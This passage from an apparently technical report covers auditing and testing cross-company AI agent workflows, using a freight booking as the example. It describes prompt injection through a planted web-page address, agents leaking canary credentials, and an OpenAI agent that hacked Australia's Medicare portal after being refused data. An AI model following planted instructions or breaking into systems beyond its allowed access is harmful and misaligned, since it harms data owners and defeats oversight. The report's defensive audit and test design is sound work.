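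The trade-off is easiest to see for money. Suppose the broker earns €300 for booking the €5,200 truck, but has to pay for the truck if nobody approved it. If p is the chance that the approval claim is false, booking without a check earns (1 − p) × 300 − p × 5,200 on average. Refusing is better than booking when p exceeds about 5.5%, because this average is then negative. Asking the manager is usually better than either. If asking costs €10 and always gives the right answer, it is the best choice for any p between about 0.2% and 97%.

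People don't always give the right answer, though. In an earlier consent system Kadaboina built for human users, the median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. A manager who gets fifty requests a day may approve them just as quickly, so the broker should ask only when the answer could change the decision. The answer also has to arrive in time. Fernandez's protocol allows 24 hours for a review, but a carrier is unlikely to hold a truck that long.

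The calculation is less useful for taint. An attacker chooses when to plant an instruction, so past experience with honest clients is a poor guide to p, and nobody can easily price a leaked rate list. There it is safer to block the single message or value that lacks proof and let the rest of the task continue. For the freight booking, the broker's policy could look like this:

| Request | Evidence | Decision | Cost to an honest client |
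|---|---|---|---|
| Book a truck at €4,700 | signed budget of €5,300 | allow | none |
| Book a truck at €5,200 | "approval check passed" | pause and ask the manufacturer's manager | a wait, and perhaps the truck |
| Book a truck at €5,200 | signed approval, revocation list 12 minutes old | allow, and pass the approval to the carrier | none |
| Book a truck at €5,200 | signed approval, revocation list three hours old | fetch a new list first | usually a few seconds |
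| Book a truck at €6,300 | signed budget of €5,300 | refuse | the truck, unless the manufacturer changes its limit |
| Quote €4,800 to the carrier | a label the software doesn't know | remove the figure and book | some bargaining power |
| Send a confirmation to the warehouse | no statement about untrusted content | book, hold the message and ask the manufacturer | a late confirmation |
| Send a confirmation to the address in the notes | signed statement that the task is tainted | book, but refuse the message | a telephone call, if the address was genuine |

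## Auditing a task across several organizations' logs

A gateway decides on each request using the evidence it has at the time, and some wrong decisions are discovered only later. Suppose every request in the original freight booking went through. A month later, the manufacturer notices that the task cost €10,500 instead of the permitted €10,000, and that a stranger has received a delivery confirmation. To find out how this happened and which company is responsible, it has to reconstruct the task from three companies' logs, only one of which it controls. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, observe that when several organizations run parts of a system, generally no one can monitor all of it. The organizations may even be competitors reluctant to share information.

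### What each company should log

| Event | Manufacturer | Broker | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates ordered for €4,200 | sends | | |
| Price list opened | reads | | |
| Terminal's web page opened | reads | | |
| Freight handed over | sends | receives | |
| Rival's €4,800 mentioned | | sends | receives |
| Truck booked at €6,300 | | sends | receives |
| Confirmation sent to the planted address | | requests | sends |
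| Booking reported back | receives | sends | |

Each of the last five events involved two of the three companies, so each event should appear in two logs. The crate supplier also has a record of the first event. Only the manufacturer knows that its agent opened the price list and the web page.

Each gateway should log every call and message that reaches it, including those it refuses. Each entry should record the time, the agent, the task number, the contents and any labels. It should also record the gateway's decision, the version of the rules it applied and the history claims it relied on. An auditor who didn't know the version might judge the booking by a rule that the manufacturer introduced a week later. If the broker's log left out the claims, it would show a booking at €6,300, but not that the gateway had allowed it because of the words "approval check passed".

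### Joining the records

An auditor with access to all three logs can trace the stray confirmation backwards:

1. The carrier's log contains the confirmation and the broker's request to send it.
2. The broker's log contains the same request, and before it the manufacturer's message with the address.
3. The manufacturer's log contains the same message, and everything its agent had read before writing it. A search for the address leads to the web page.

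An auditor moves from one company's log to another's by finding a message that both companies recorded. The two entries are most reliably matched by a hash of the exact message, which each company can compute on its own. A shared task number speeds up the search, but like a trace number, it is only as reliable as the programs that copied it. Timestamps are even less reliable, because if a carrier's clock is three seconds slow, a booking can appear to arrive before the broker sent it. To establish the sequence of events, the auditor should rely on the order of entries within each log and the fact that a message is always sent before it is received.

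The entries also have to identify exactly what they refer to. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026), a design study from November, describes a compliance service that checks a supplier's offer. The supplier then revises the offer, and the buyer accepts the new terms. Separate logs could show an offer, a successful check and an acceptance, even though nobody had checked the terms the buyer accepted. In the study's system, as in the ATP draft, each record refers to earlier ones by content hash, so a check of the first offer can't be mistaken for a check of the second. In the freight booking, such a reference in the "approval check passed" entry would have shown that the check was for a price of €4,800.

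### Merkle logs

So far, the auditor has assumed that nobody has edited the logs. But once the manufacturer hears about the stray confirmation, it could delete the entry for the web page and renumber the rest.

A *Merkle tree* makes such changes detectable by combining all the entries into one hash. Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, use this form for agents' logs:

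Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ eᵢ) for each entry eᵢ
N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right) for each pair of hashes

The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the *root*, remains. It puts a different first byte before an entry than before a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. At intervals, the log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

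An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log without revealing the other entries. Suppose the log has eight entries and the web page is the third. The proof consists of L₄, the hash of entry 4; N₁₋₂, the hash that covers entries 1 and 2; and N₅₋₈, the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the third entry, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₋₄, combines that with N₁₋₂ to get N₁₋₄, and combines that with N₅₋₈ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

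A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had six entries at the hand-over and has eight now. The two roots are:

old root = H(0x01 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₆)
new root = H(0x01 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N₅₋₆ ‖ N₇₋₈))

The broker can compute both roots from N₁₋₄, N₅₋₆ and N₇₋₈. If they match the two signed roots, the manufacturer has only added entries since the hand-over.

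This works only if someone outside the manufacturer has kept the old root. Otherwise, the manufacturer can build a new tree that omits the web page and sign its root. The simplest precaution is to send the current signed root with every hand-over.

| What happened to the web page's entry | Does the log expose it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed or removed it after the hand-over | yes, the old and new roots don't fit together |
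| Somebody changed or removed it before a root left the company | no |
| The gateway added it only after the hand-over | yes, the old root doesn't cover it |
| The manufacturer shows the broker and the auditor different logs | only if they compare roots |
| The gateway recorded false contents | no |
| The gateway never recorded the page | no |

Some related structures can also prove that an entry is absent from a log, but like the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier, they can't prove that every page was recorded.

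### Comparing both sides of a message

An event that one company leaves out may still be in another company's log. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that makes both sides of every exchange commit to having logged it. Each log is a chain of hashes:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

where sₖ is the entry's number, tₖ its type (such as "sent") and cₖ its contents. When the broker mentions the rival's €4,800 to the carrier, the exchange would go like this:

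1. The broker logs the message as sent. It sends the message with the previous hash, the entry's number, and a signature over the number and the new hash.
2. The carrier recomputes the new hash from the message and checks the signature. If the signature is wrong, it discards the message.
3. The carrier logs the message as received, together with the broker's signature, and returns a signature over its own new hash.

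Each signature commits the signer to the new entry and everything before it. If the broker later produces a log without the €4,800 quote, the carrier can show a signed hash that doesn't match any entry in this log, and anyone can verify that the broker changed the log. The broker also can't invent a message from the carrier, because the entry would lack the carrier's signature.

A company could try to keep two logs. In Haeberlen and colleagues' example, a server with 10 units of storage grants 5 to one client and 8 to another. Each grant looks correct to its client, but together they exceed the limit. A broker with €5,300 to spend could similarly book a €4,900 truck at each of two carriers and keep a separate log for each. PeerReview prevents this by assigning *witnesses* to every participant. Everyone who receives a signed hash passes it to the signer's witnesses, who demand one continuous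 log containing all the hashes. The manufacturer could be the broker's witness, but it would discover the second booking only if the second carrier forwarded the broker's signed hash.

Witnesses also check whether the participant behaved correctly by running a reference copy of its software on the logged inputs and comparing the outputs with the log. This requires software that always responds to the same inputs in the same way. A gateway's monitor does this, but an agent built on a language model usually doesn't. An auditor could therefore treat the model's requests as inputs and replay only the monitor to see whether the broker applied the agreed rules. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest checking the log directly against written rules where these exist.

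In one test, three computers in a peer-to-peer email system falsely denied that a stored item existed, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. Signing added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request and reply, which is negligible for calls between companies. Checking added more overhead, and with five witnesses per participant, the email system's average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

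PeerReview can't check what a participant reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which nobody can detect without another station nearby or a satellite image. The web page is also an outside input, and if the manufacturer's gateway doesn't log it, every message between the three companies still has two matching records. An event that only dishonest parties saw can also go undetected. If the broker and the carrier both leave out a message between them, the manufacturer has no record of it to compare.

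### When a company refuses or has deleted its records

If the carrier doesn't answer when the auditor asks for its log, it may be hiding something, or its server may be down. PeerReview classes such a participant as *suspected*, and one that has signed contradictory records as *exposed*. The suspicion ends when the participant answers. Until then, the others can refuse to deal with it, which gives an honest company a good reason to reply.

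The auditor can often recover part of a missing log from the companies that exchanged messages with its owner. For example, if the broker kept its booking request and the carrier's signed acknowledgement, the broker can recompute the carrier's hash and show that the carrier logged exactly this request, even if the carrier later deleted its log. Records of anything only one company saw are lost for good if that company deletes them, so the manufacturer's entry for the web page has no backup.

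Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months. Proof that someone changed a log remains valid after the log is gone, because anyone can check it without the original entries. A suspicion without proof may lapse. The three companies should agree on one retention period, since the shortest period limits how far back an auditor can compare their logs. They can keep the signatures longer than the messages. In PeerReview, a signed hash takes 156 bytes, so a million of them fit in 156 megabytes.

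A missing record also doesn't prove that nothing happened. Eberhardt and Habiba describe an airline that accepts a hotel's offer for 72,000 UAE dirhams and hears nothing by the deadline. The hotel may have confirmed the booking in a delayed message, so the airline should keep the money reserved until it receives the hotel's signed confirmation or refusal. An auditor checking a spending limit should likewise count the money reserved for an unresolved booking as spent.

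### Who runs a shared log

Companies can each keep their own log and exchange signatures, as in PeerReview, or they can submit their records to a common service. Malkapuram and colleagues propose a common service for A2A. Their design gives each agent an identity, listed on its agent card, which is a hash of the agent's public key, its provider's web domain and a timestamp. For every action, the agent signs an event containing this identity, the type of action, the time and a hash of the context, such as the version of the policy in force. A "lineage store" adds the event to a Merkle log.

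A later agent or an auditor normally asks a "proof server" rather than searching the log itself. The server collects the inclusion and consistency proofs from one or more logs, checks them and signs the result. The auditor checks the signatures of the server and of the agent that took the action, then follows each event's reference to the previous event. If any check fails, the later agent must stop dealing with the caller.

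Anyone who checks only the server's signature trusts the server to have done the work honestly. The signed package also contains the proofs and the logs' signed roots, so an auditor can repeat the calculation, although the design doesn't require it. An auditor who does so must still trust the logs' keys and compare roots with others to check that everyone sees the same log. These checks don't reveal an event that an agent never submitted.

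Malkapuram and colleagues state that the proofs grow with the logarithm of the number of entries, but they report no measurements. Their worked example is an application for FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, with five agent actions and six human approvals. It computes each new root from the previous root and the new event, which makes a simple chain instead of a tree, so the logarithmic growth doesn't apply. They also sketch a second tree of checkpoints to shorten old proofs, but by their formula, 1,024 segments of 1,024 entries need 10 + 10 = 20 hashes, the same as one tree with all the entries. All five agents belong to one web domain, and the paper leaves federations of several domains to future work. The freight companies would have to decide who runs the proof server and which logs it covers.

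The IETF has a more mature design for the shared service, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes the design and became a standards-track document in June. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its published admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed proof that the log includes the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The log also contains the admission rules, so an auditor can see which rules applied when the service accepted a statement.

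All of SCITT's detailed examples concern software, such as a list of a program's components, but the format accepts other kinds of statement. The manufacturer's gateway could register a signed record of each step, and the broker could refuse any record without a receipt. That would stop the manufacturer from writing a convenient record after a dispute begins and claiming to have registered it earlier. The receipt has to exist before the booking, because SCITT doesn't guarantee that statements enter the log in the order issuers signed them.

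Birkholz and colleagues state that an issuer can register a false statement or withhold some statements. A receipt proves only that the issuer made the statement and that the service recorded it. SCITT doesn't depend on one central service, so the broker and the manufacturer can use different services as long as each accepts the other's receipts.

### What competitors can share

A company may not want its records in a log that others can read. It can encrypt each record or submit only a hash (salted if someone could guess the contents), but the timing and number of entries can still reveal how the company works.

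Eberhardt and Habiba examined how much competitors could share, using the example of an airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. Three hotels offer 120, 100 and 80 rooms. None may see the others' prices, the airline's budget of AED 200,000 or how many rooms are still needed. The airline therefore negotiates with each hotel in a separate thread of signed records. It keeps a private record that points to all three threads, but nothing in a hotel's thread points back to that record.

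The three bookings cost AED 72,000, 58,000 and 52,000, and the total of AED 182,000 is within the budget. Only the airline can check this, because each hotel sees only its own exchange, just as it would with an ordinary log of signed messages between two companies. An internal auditor, or anyone else who joins the airline's side later, can reconstruct the whole decision without access to the memory of the agent that made it. Eberhardt and Habiba didn't measure whether this is easier than with separate logs. They built the message system only as a test installation with one operator, and the controls on authority, money and disclosure exist only as a design.

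If the freight broker asks three carriers for quotes, it is, like the airline, the only company that can connect the three exchanges, and it may be the company under suspicion. The manufacturer would then need the right to send in an independent auditor, who could read all three exchanges and report only whether the broker followed the rules.

### The Medicare breach

The methods above assume that the companies have agreed to keep records and exchange signatures. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a server whose owner had no such agreement with OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and it had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public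 data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | the agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
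| September 11 | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | the agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and offered supporting evidence. Services Australia could test the vulnerability itself, but it depended on OpenAI to learn what the agent had been assigned to do and what it had tried before. A rule such as "stop looking for non-public data once an agency has refused access" would have depended on events at two agencies, and only OpenAI had the record that connected them. If the owner of a breached server deletes its logs after 60 days, a notice on day 83 comes too late for the two organizations to compare logs.

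In November, the Australian government announced plans to make AI breach reporting mandatory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The new regulator could penalize companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of security incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such a duty could have shortened the 29 days between August 12 and September 10. It would have helped less in the weeks before August 12, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't yet found in its own logs.

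### What an audit can do for a rule

With complete logs, the auditor of the freight booking could reach these findings:

| Rule | What the joined logs show | Whose step went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | the check covered €4,800, and the broker booked at €6,300 | the manufacturer's vague claim, and the broker's reliance on it |
| Taint, messages | the address went from the web page into the notes and then to the carrier | the manufacturer's, for sending it without a mark |
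| Taint, price list | the rate reached the broker without a label | the manufacturer's |
| Spending | the manufacturer passed on the €10,000 limit without the €4,200 already spent | the manufacturer's |

Although the logs show who did what, the contract determines who pays. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit, since an audit can find fault only with behavior that the agreed rules forbid. If the contract doesn't require the broker to check which price an approval covers, the broker did nothing wrong. The broker can also defend itself by using the logs to prove that the manufacturer's message arrived without a taint mark.

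The prospect of an audit can also discourage violations. Suppose a broker can earn €300 by booking a truck without the required approval, and the manufacturer audits one task in twenty. If an audit always finds the violation, the broker loses on average only when the penalty exceeds €6,000. No penalty can deter an omission that the audit can't find, such as the unrecorded web page. The threat also works only on companies. It doesn't deter the stranger who planted the address, and an agent that follows a planted instruction is unlikely to take its operator's contract into account.

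Haeberlen and colleagues caution that accountability alone isn't enough when a fault does serious, irreversible damage, such as a cash machine paying out money. The taint rule has the same problem, because the manufacturer can't take back the confirmation or make the carrier forget the rival's rate. A quick audit may still catch a breach of the spending rule in time. If the companies compared their logs every hour and the truck left the next morning, the manufacturer could discover the €10,500 and ask the carrier to cancel.

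## Testing whether a rule survives the hand-over

The manufacturer can run test bookings before it accepts the broker and the carrier as partners. These tests can reveal many of the failures that an audit would explain only after the money was spent and the price list had leaked. The manufacturer needs test accounts at both companies, with made-up trucks and prices, and access to everything their gateways and booking systems store during the tests.

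### Ordinary tasks first

The first runs should contain no attack and no fault, because agents can break a taint rule just by doing their work. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often this happens when one agent uses eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a web browser and a command line. All the servers were honest, and nobody planted instructions. The researchers put *canaries*, fake credentials that look real and are easy to search for, in the files, tables and web pages. If the agent read a canary in one place and later wrote it to another, a program counted the run as a leak.

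Of the 147 tasks, 108 involved moving information out of a place that held credentials. Another 27 were similar but gave the agent no reason to touch the credentials, and 12 were harmless controls. Five models did 723 runs each, 3,615 in total. Some tasks, such as copying a whole project to a new folder, required the agent to copy the credentials too. Others asked for something like a report or a script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. The table covers the 387 runs per model in workspaces with realistic credentials, and the "avoidable" column counts only tasks that didn't require copying them:

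| Model | All leaks | Avoidable leaks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

The type of task predicted avoidable leaks better than the choice of model. All five models leaked most often when they moved content from a web page into a local file or database, in 67% to 92% of runs. When an agent came across credentials by chance, for example while writing tests, the rate was at most 5%. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to update a database to match a team directory on a web page, and it also copied two users' access keys. An agent that reads a web page receives all of its content, including any keys, whereas a database query can leave out the column that contains them.

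Instructions reduced the leaks, though not equally for every model. A general privacy reminder lowered GPT-5.4's avoidable leaks from 13.9% to 8.1%. Rules that named the types of credential lowered them to 1.4%, and a detailed explanation with examples lowered them to 0.3% without reducing the share of tasks completed. The same detailed explanation lowered MiniMax-M2.7's leaks from 50.9% to 26.9% of runs, counting all leaks and not only avoidable ones. The manufacturer should therefore test with the model that the broker uses.

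Li and colleagues also tested a guard that blocks tainted values when the agent tries to write them. In 39 pairs of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on web-page tasks, the leak rate fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no measurable loss of completed tasks. They had earlier reported a much better result for the guard across all five models, but withdrew it because they couldn't reproduce it. In a larger but less controlled comparison, canaries also reached the agent through a page-fetching tool that the guard didn't treat as a source of taint.

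The evaluation has other limits. The researchers wrote all the tasks and ran them in one test installation, so no task passed between companies. The search finds only exact copies or long fragments. When a language model reviewed 150 runs that the search had marked as clean, it flagged 12, mostly because the agent had named a type of secret without giving its value. Newer models may have different rates, but the method suits the freight booking well. A made-up freight rate of €4,837 works better as a canary than €4,800, which could appear in a message by coincidence.

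### Eight faults

Next, the tester breaks one thing at a time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes how to do this with *interceptors*, small programs placed between an agent and its tools or other agents. Interceptors leave the agent's code unchanged and log each fault in a separate record, so the tester knows which runs contained a fault.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result | Sign of failure |
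|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped label | delete the list of permitted readers from the €4,800 | the broker's gateway treats the figure as restricted | the carrier receives the figure |
| Missing parent record | withhold the web page's record, M2 | the receiver refuses, or waits for M2 | a booking without M2 |
| Earlier token reused | present the 10:00 token after the agent has read the web page | refusal | an outside message |
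| Approval replayed | present one €5,200 approval twice, then to another carrier | one booking | two or more bookings |
| Two branches, one budget | drop the reply to a booking | the money stays reserved | bookings above €10,000 in total |
| Unknown label | rename "readers" to a word the broker's software doesn't know | the data goes no further | normal processing without a warning |
| Paraphrased secret | make the agent write "just under five thousand" | the gateway stops the message because of the context's label | the carrier receives the hint |
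| Unreachable log | disconnect the gateway from its log | no booking | a booking without a log entry |

Software can follow a published format and still fail one of these tests. Under Nennemann's draft, for example, an unknown label in an extension field is accepted without an error. The draft lets a receiver wait for a delayed parent record, as long as it doesn't treat the new record as verified in the meantime. It also advises against error messages that reveal whether a particular parent exists, so the tester has to look in the receiver's log to find out which check caused a refusal.

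Tests of tokens and approvals need a second variant, where the evidence is valid but belongs to something else, such as a token from another client's task. For approvals, *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), an individual IETF draft, describes the action once and has each piece of evidence refer to it by hash, so changing the price by €10 should break the link.

The tester should judge the outcome by the carrier's stored bookings and messages, because an agent may report a refusal after booking a truck. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) scores its tests this way and counts a refusal as correct when the policy requires one.

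The tester needs a method other than a text search to detect a paraphrase. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while hiding a secret word. The word never appeared, but a guesser shown two stories could pick the one written with that secret up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The freight test could use a price list with €4,800 in half of the runs and €5,900 in the other half. If a judge reading the messages to the carrier can tell the two groups apart more often than chance, information about the price is getting through.

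### Three of the faults in the freight booking

In the dropped-label test, the manufacturer sends the €4,800 price with a label that permits only itself and the broker to read it, and the interceptor deletes the label. If the manufacturer signed the message together with its labels, the signature no longer verifies and the broker's gateway should refuse the message. In a second run, the manufacturer's gateway omits the label before signing, so the signature is valid, and the broker's gateway should treat the unlabelled price as restricted. A script should make the broker's agent quote the price to the carrier. Otherwise the model might never mention it, and the test would pass even if the gateway failed to restrict the price.

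The tester should also compare the request that the gateway recorded with the one the manufacturer sent. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that checks agents' calls at four places. In 217 cases, Shaw removed an argument before the request reached the policy service. In 97 of them, the decision stayed the same, so only the recorded request revealed the fault.

**Two branches and one budget.** Suppose the manufacturer has spent nothing and gives two brokers €5,000 each.

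1. The second broker books a truck at €4,900.
2. The first broker requests a different truck, also at €4,900. The carrier books it, but the interceptor drops the reply.
3. The request times out, and the manufacturer's gateway has to decide what happens to the first broker's €5,000.

A faulty gateway treats the booking as failed and gives the €5,000 to the second broker, which books another truck at €4,900. The carriers' records now show €14,700. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which a grant for two payments ends up funding three. In the paper's design, the money stays reserved until there is authenticated proof of whether the action happened. The first broker's €4,900 would still count, leaving €200 of the €10,000, so the gateway would refuse the third truck. The tester has to add up the carriers'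 bookings, because the faulty gateway's counter would show only €9,800.

The first broker might also send its request again. In fault tests in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), simple systems repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases after a crash or a duplicate delivery. A system with a full set of safeguards, including a fixed number for each action, which the target checked, repeated none. But the number only prevents a second booking. When Xu disabled the step that queries the target for the outcome, the system still repeated nothing, but in all 100 crashes just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place.

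The tester disconnects the broker's gateway from its log just as the agent requests an approved truck at €5,200. The gateway should refuse the request, because nobody could audit the booking later. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a policy service built to refuse in this situation. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database and a full disk. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision the service returned was in its log.

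Shaw then changed a setting so that the service could answer before its log entry was on disk. Five database crashes lost seven decisions, yet all five logs passed their integrity checks, because a hash chain without its newest entries is still a valid chain. The tester therefore needs a separate list of all requests and answers. Changing the setting also showed that the test could detect a loss. Each of the eight tests needs a similar control, in which the protection is turned off and the test should fail.

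The broker's settings also matter, because the service's default lets a call go ahead when the client gets no decision. Only a stricter setting refuses the call. An "allow" in the log also doesn't prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, the log contained decisions for 287 requests whose senders never got an answer.

### What to measure

**Rule violations.** *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reports both the share of sensitive items that leak and the share of runs with at least one leak. If one of twenty rates leaks in every run, the share of items is 5% and the share of runs is 100%. A single leaked rate breaks the manufacturer's rule, so the share of runs matters more here.

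**Legitimate tasks blocked.** A gateway that refuses everything has no violations, so the tester should run the same harmless tasks with its checks on and off. *APPA* reports no successful attacks in 720 runs, with 64% to 77% of tasks completed. Without the suggestions that help a blocked agent continue, completion on a second set of tasks fell to 35%, still with no successful attacks. The tests should include long tasks, because restrictions accumulate as labels spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that better system design reduces this loss but can't fully prevent it.

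Average delay can hide the slowest requests. On Windows, Xu's full safeguards raised the median time per action by about 91 milliseconds, but the 95th-percentile time rose by 1.32 seconds. They also added about 10 kilobytes of storage per action. In Shaw's comparison, a decision took a median of 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's own program and 91.8 milliseconds through an MCP gateway. Both studies ran everything on one machine, so the freight test should run over the companies' real connections. It should also count the bytes that labels, tokens and records add to each message.

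**Hand-overs with usable history.** History is usable if the receiver can verify and apply every fact its rules require. Suppose 180 of 200 test hand-overs carry signed history, the history is recent enough in 150 of those, and the broker's software can interpret the labels in 120 of the 150. Then 60% of the hand-overs have usable history. The other 80 test only what the broker does without it.

A test report needs a separate column for cases that the test software couldn't send. Shaw's software couldn't send 1,195 of 1,540 cases through the MCP gateway, mostly because of how the software was configured. The other 345 all gave the correct match, so a report on those alone would have shown a 100% correct match rate.

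The manufacturer should set its limits before the tests begin. For ordinary tasks, it can choose a maximum violation rate, since the result depends partly on the model. For the eight faults, a single violation is a good reason to reject the system until someone has fixed the cause, because the gateway should give the expected result whatever the model does.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the system passes every test. If it fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

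p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. Zero failures in 600 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, and zero in 24 gives about 12%. A system that passes all 24 tests could still fail more than one time in ten.

This calculation requires trials that are independent and representative of real use. AIP's 600 rejected attacks repeat six tests a hundred times each, so they count as only six trials, which give a bound of about 39%. Shaw makes a similar point about the missing log entries. Treating all 125,112 returned decisions as separate trials would give a bound of 0.0024%, but losses are likely only in the moments around a fault, and most faults occurred just five times. Five clean trials give a bound of about 45%. Xu warns that the study's 7,513 trials per platform reuse only 24 cases.

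Attacks chosen by a designer are neither independent nor representative. Yocam and colleagues' mediator stopped 24 hidden payloads, but an attacker can keep looking for one that it doesn't stop and then use it every time. In Shaw's comparison, for example, one of the four checking points, a hook in a coding agent, never consulted the policy service if an argument contained an integer of 2⁵³ or more. Depending on the settings, the system then either refused the call without recording a decision or let it through unchecked.

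Of 1,360 generated cases, 5 triggered this defect, or about 0.4%, which is within the bound from 600 clean trials. But an agent following a planted instruction could trigger it on every call by writing one large number. So the manufacturer should also give a few skilled people the full design of the gateways and let them change their attacks after each refusal. Any attack that works becomes a permanent test, but even a long search that finds nothing doesn't provide a failure rate.
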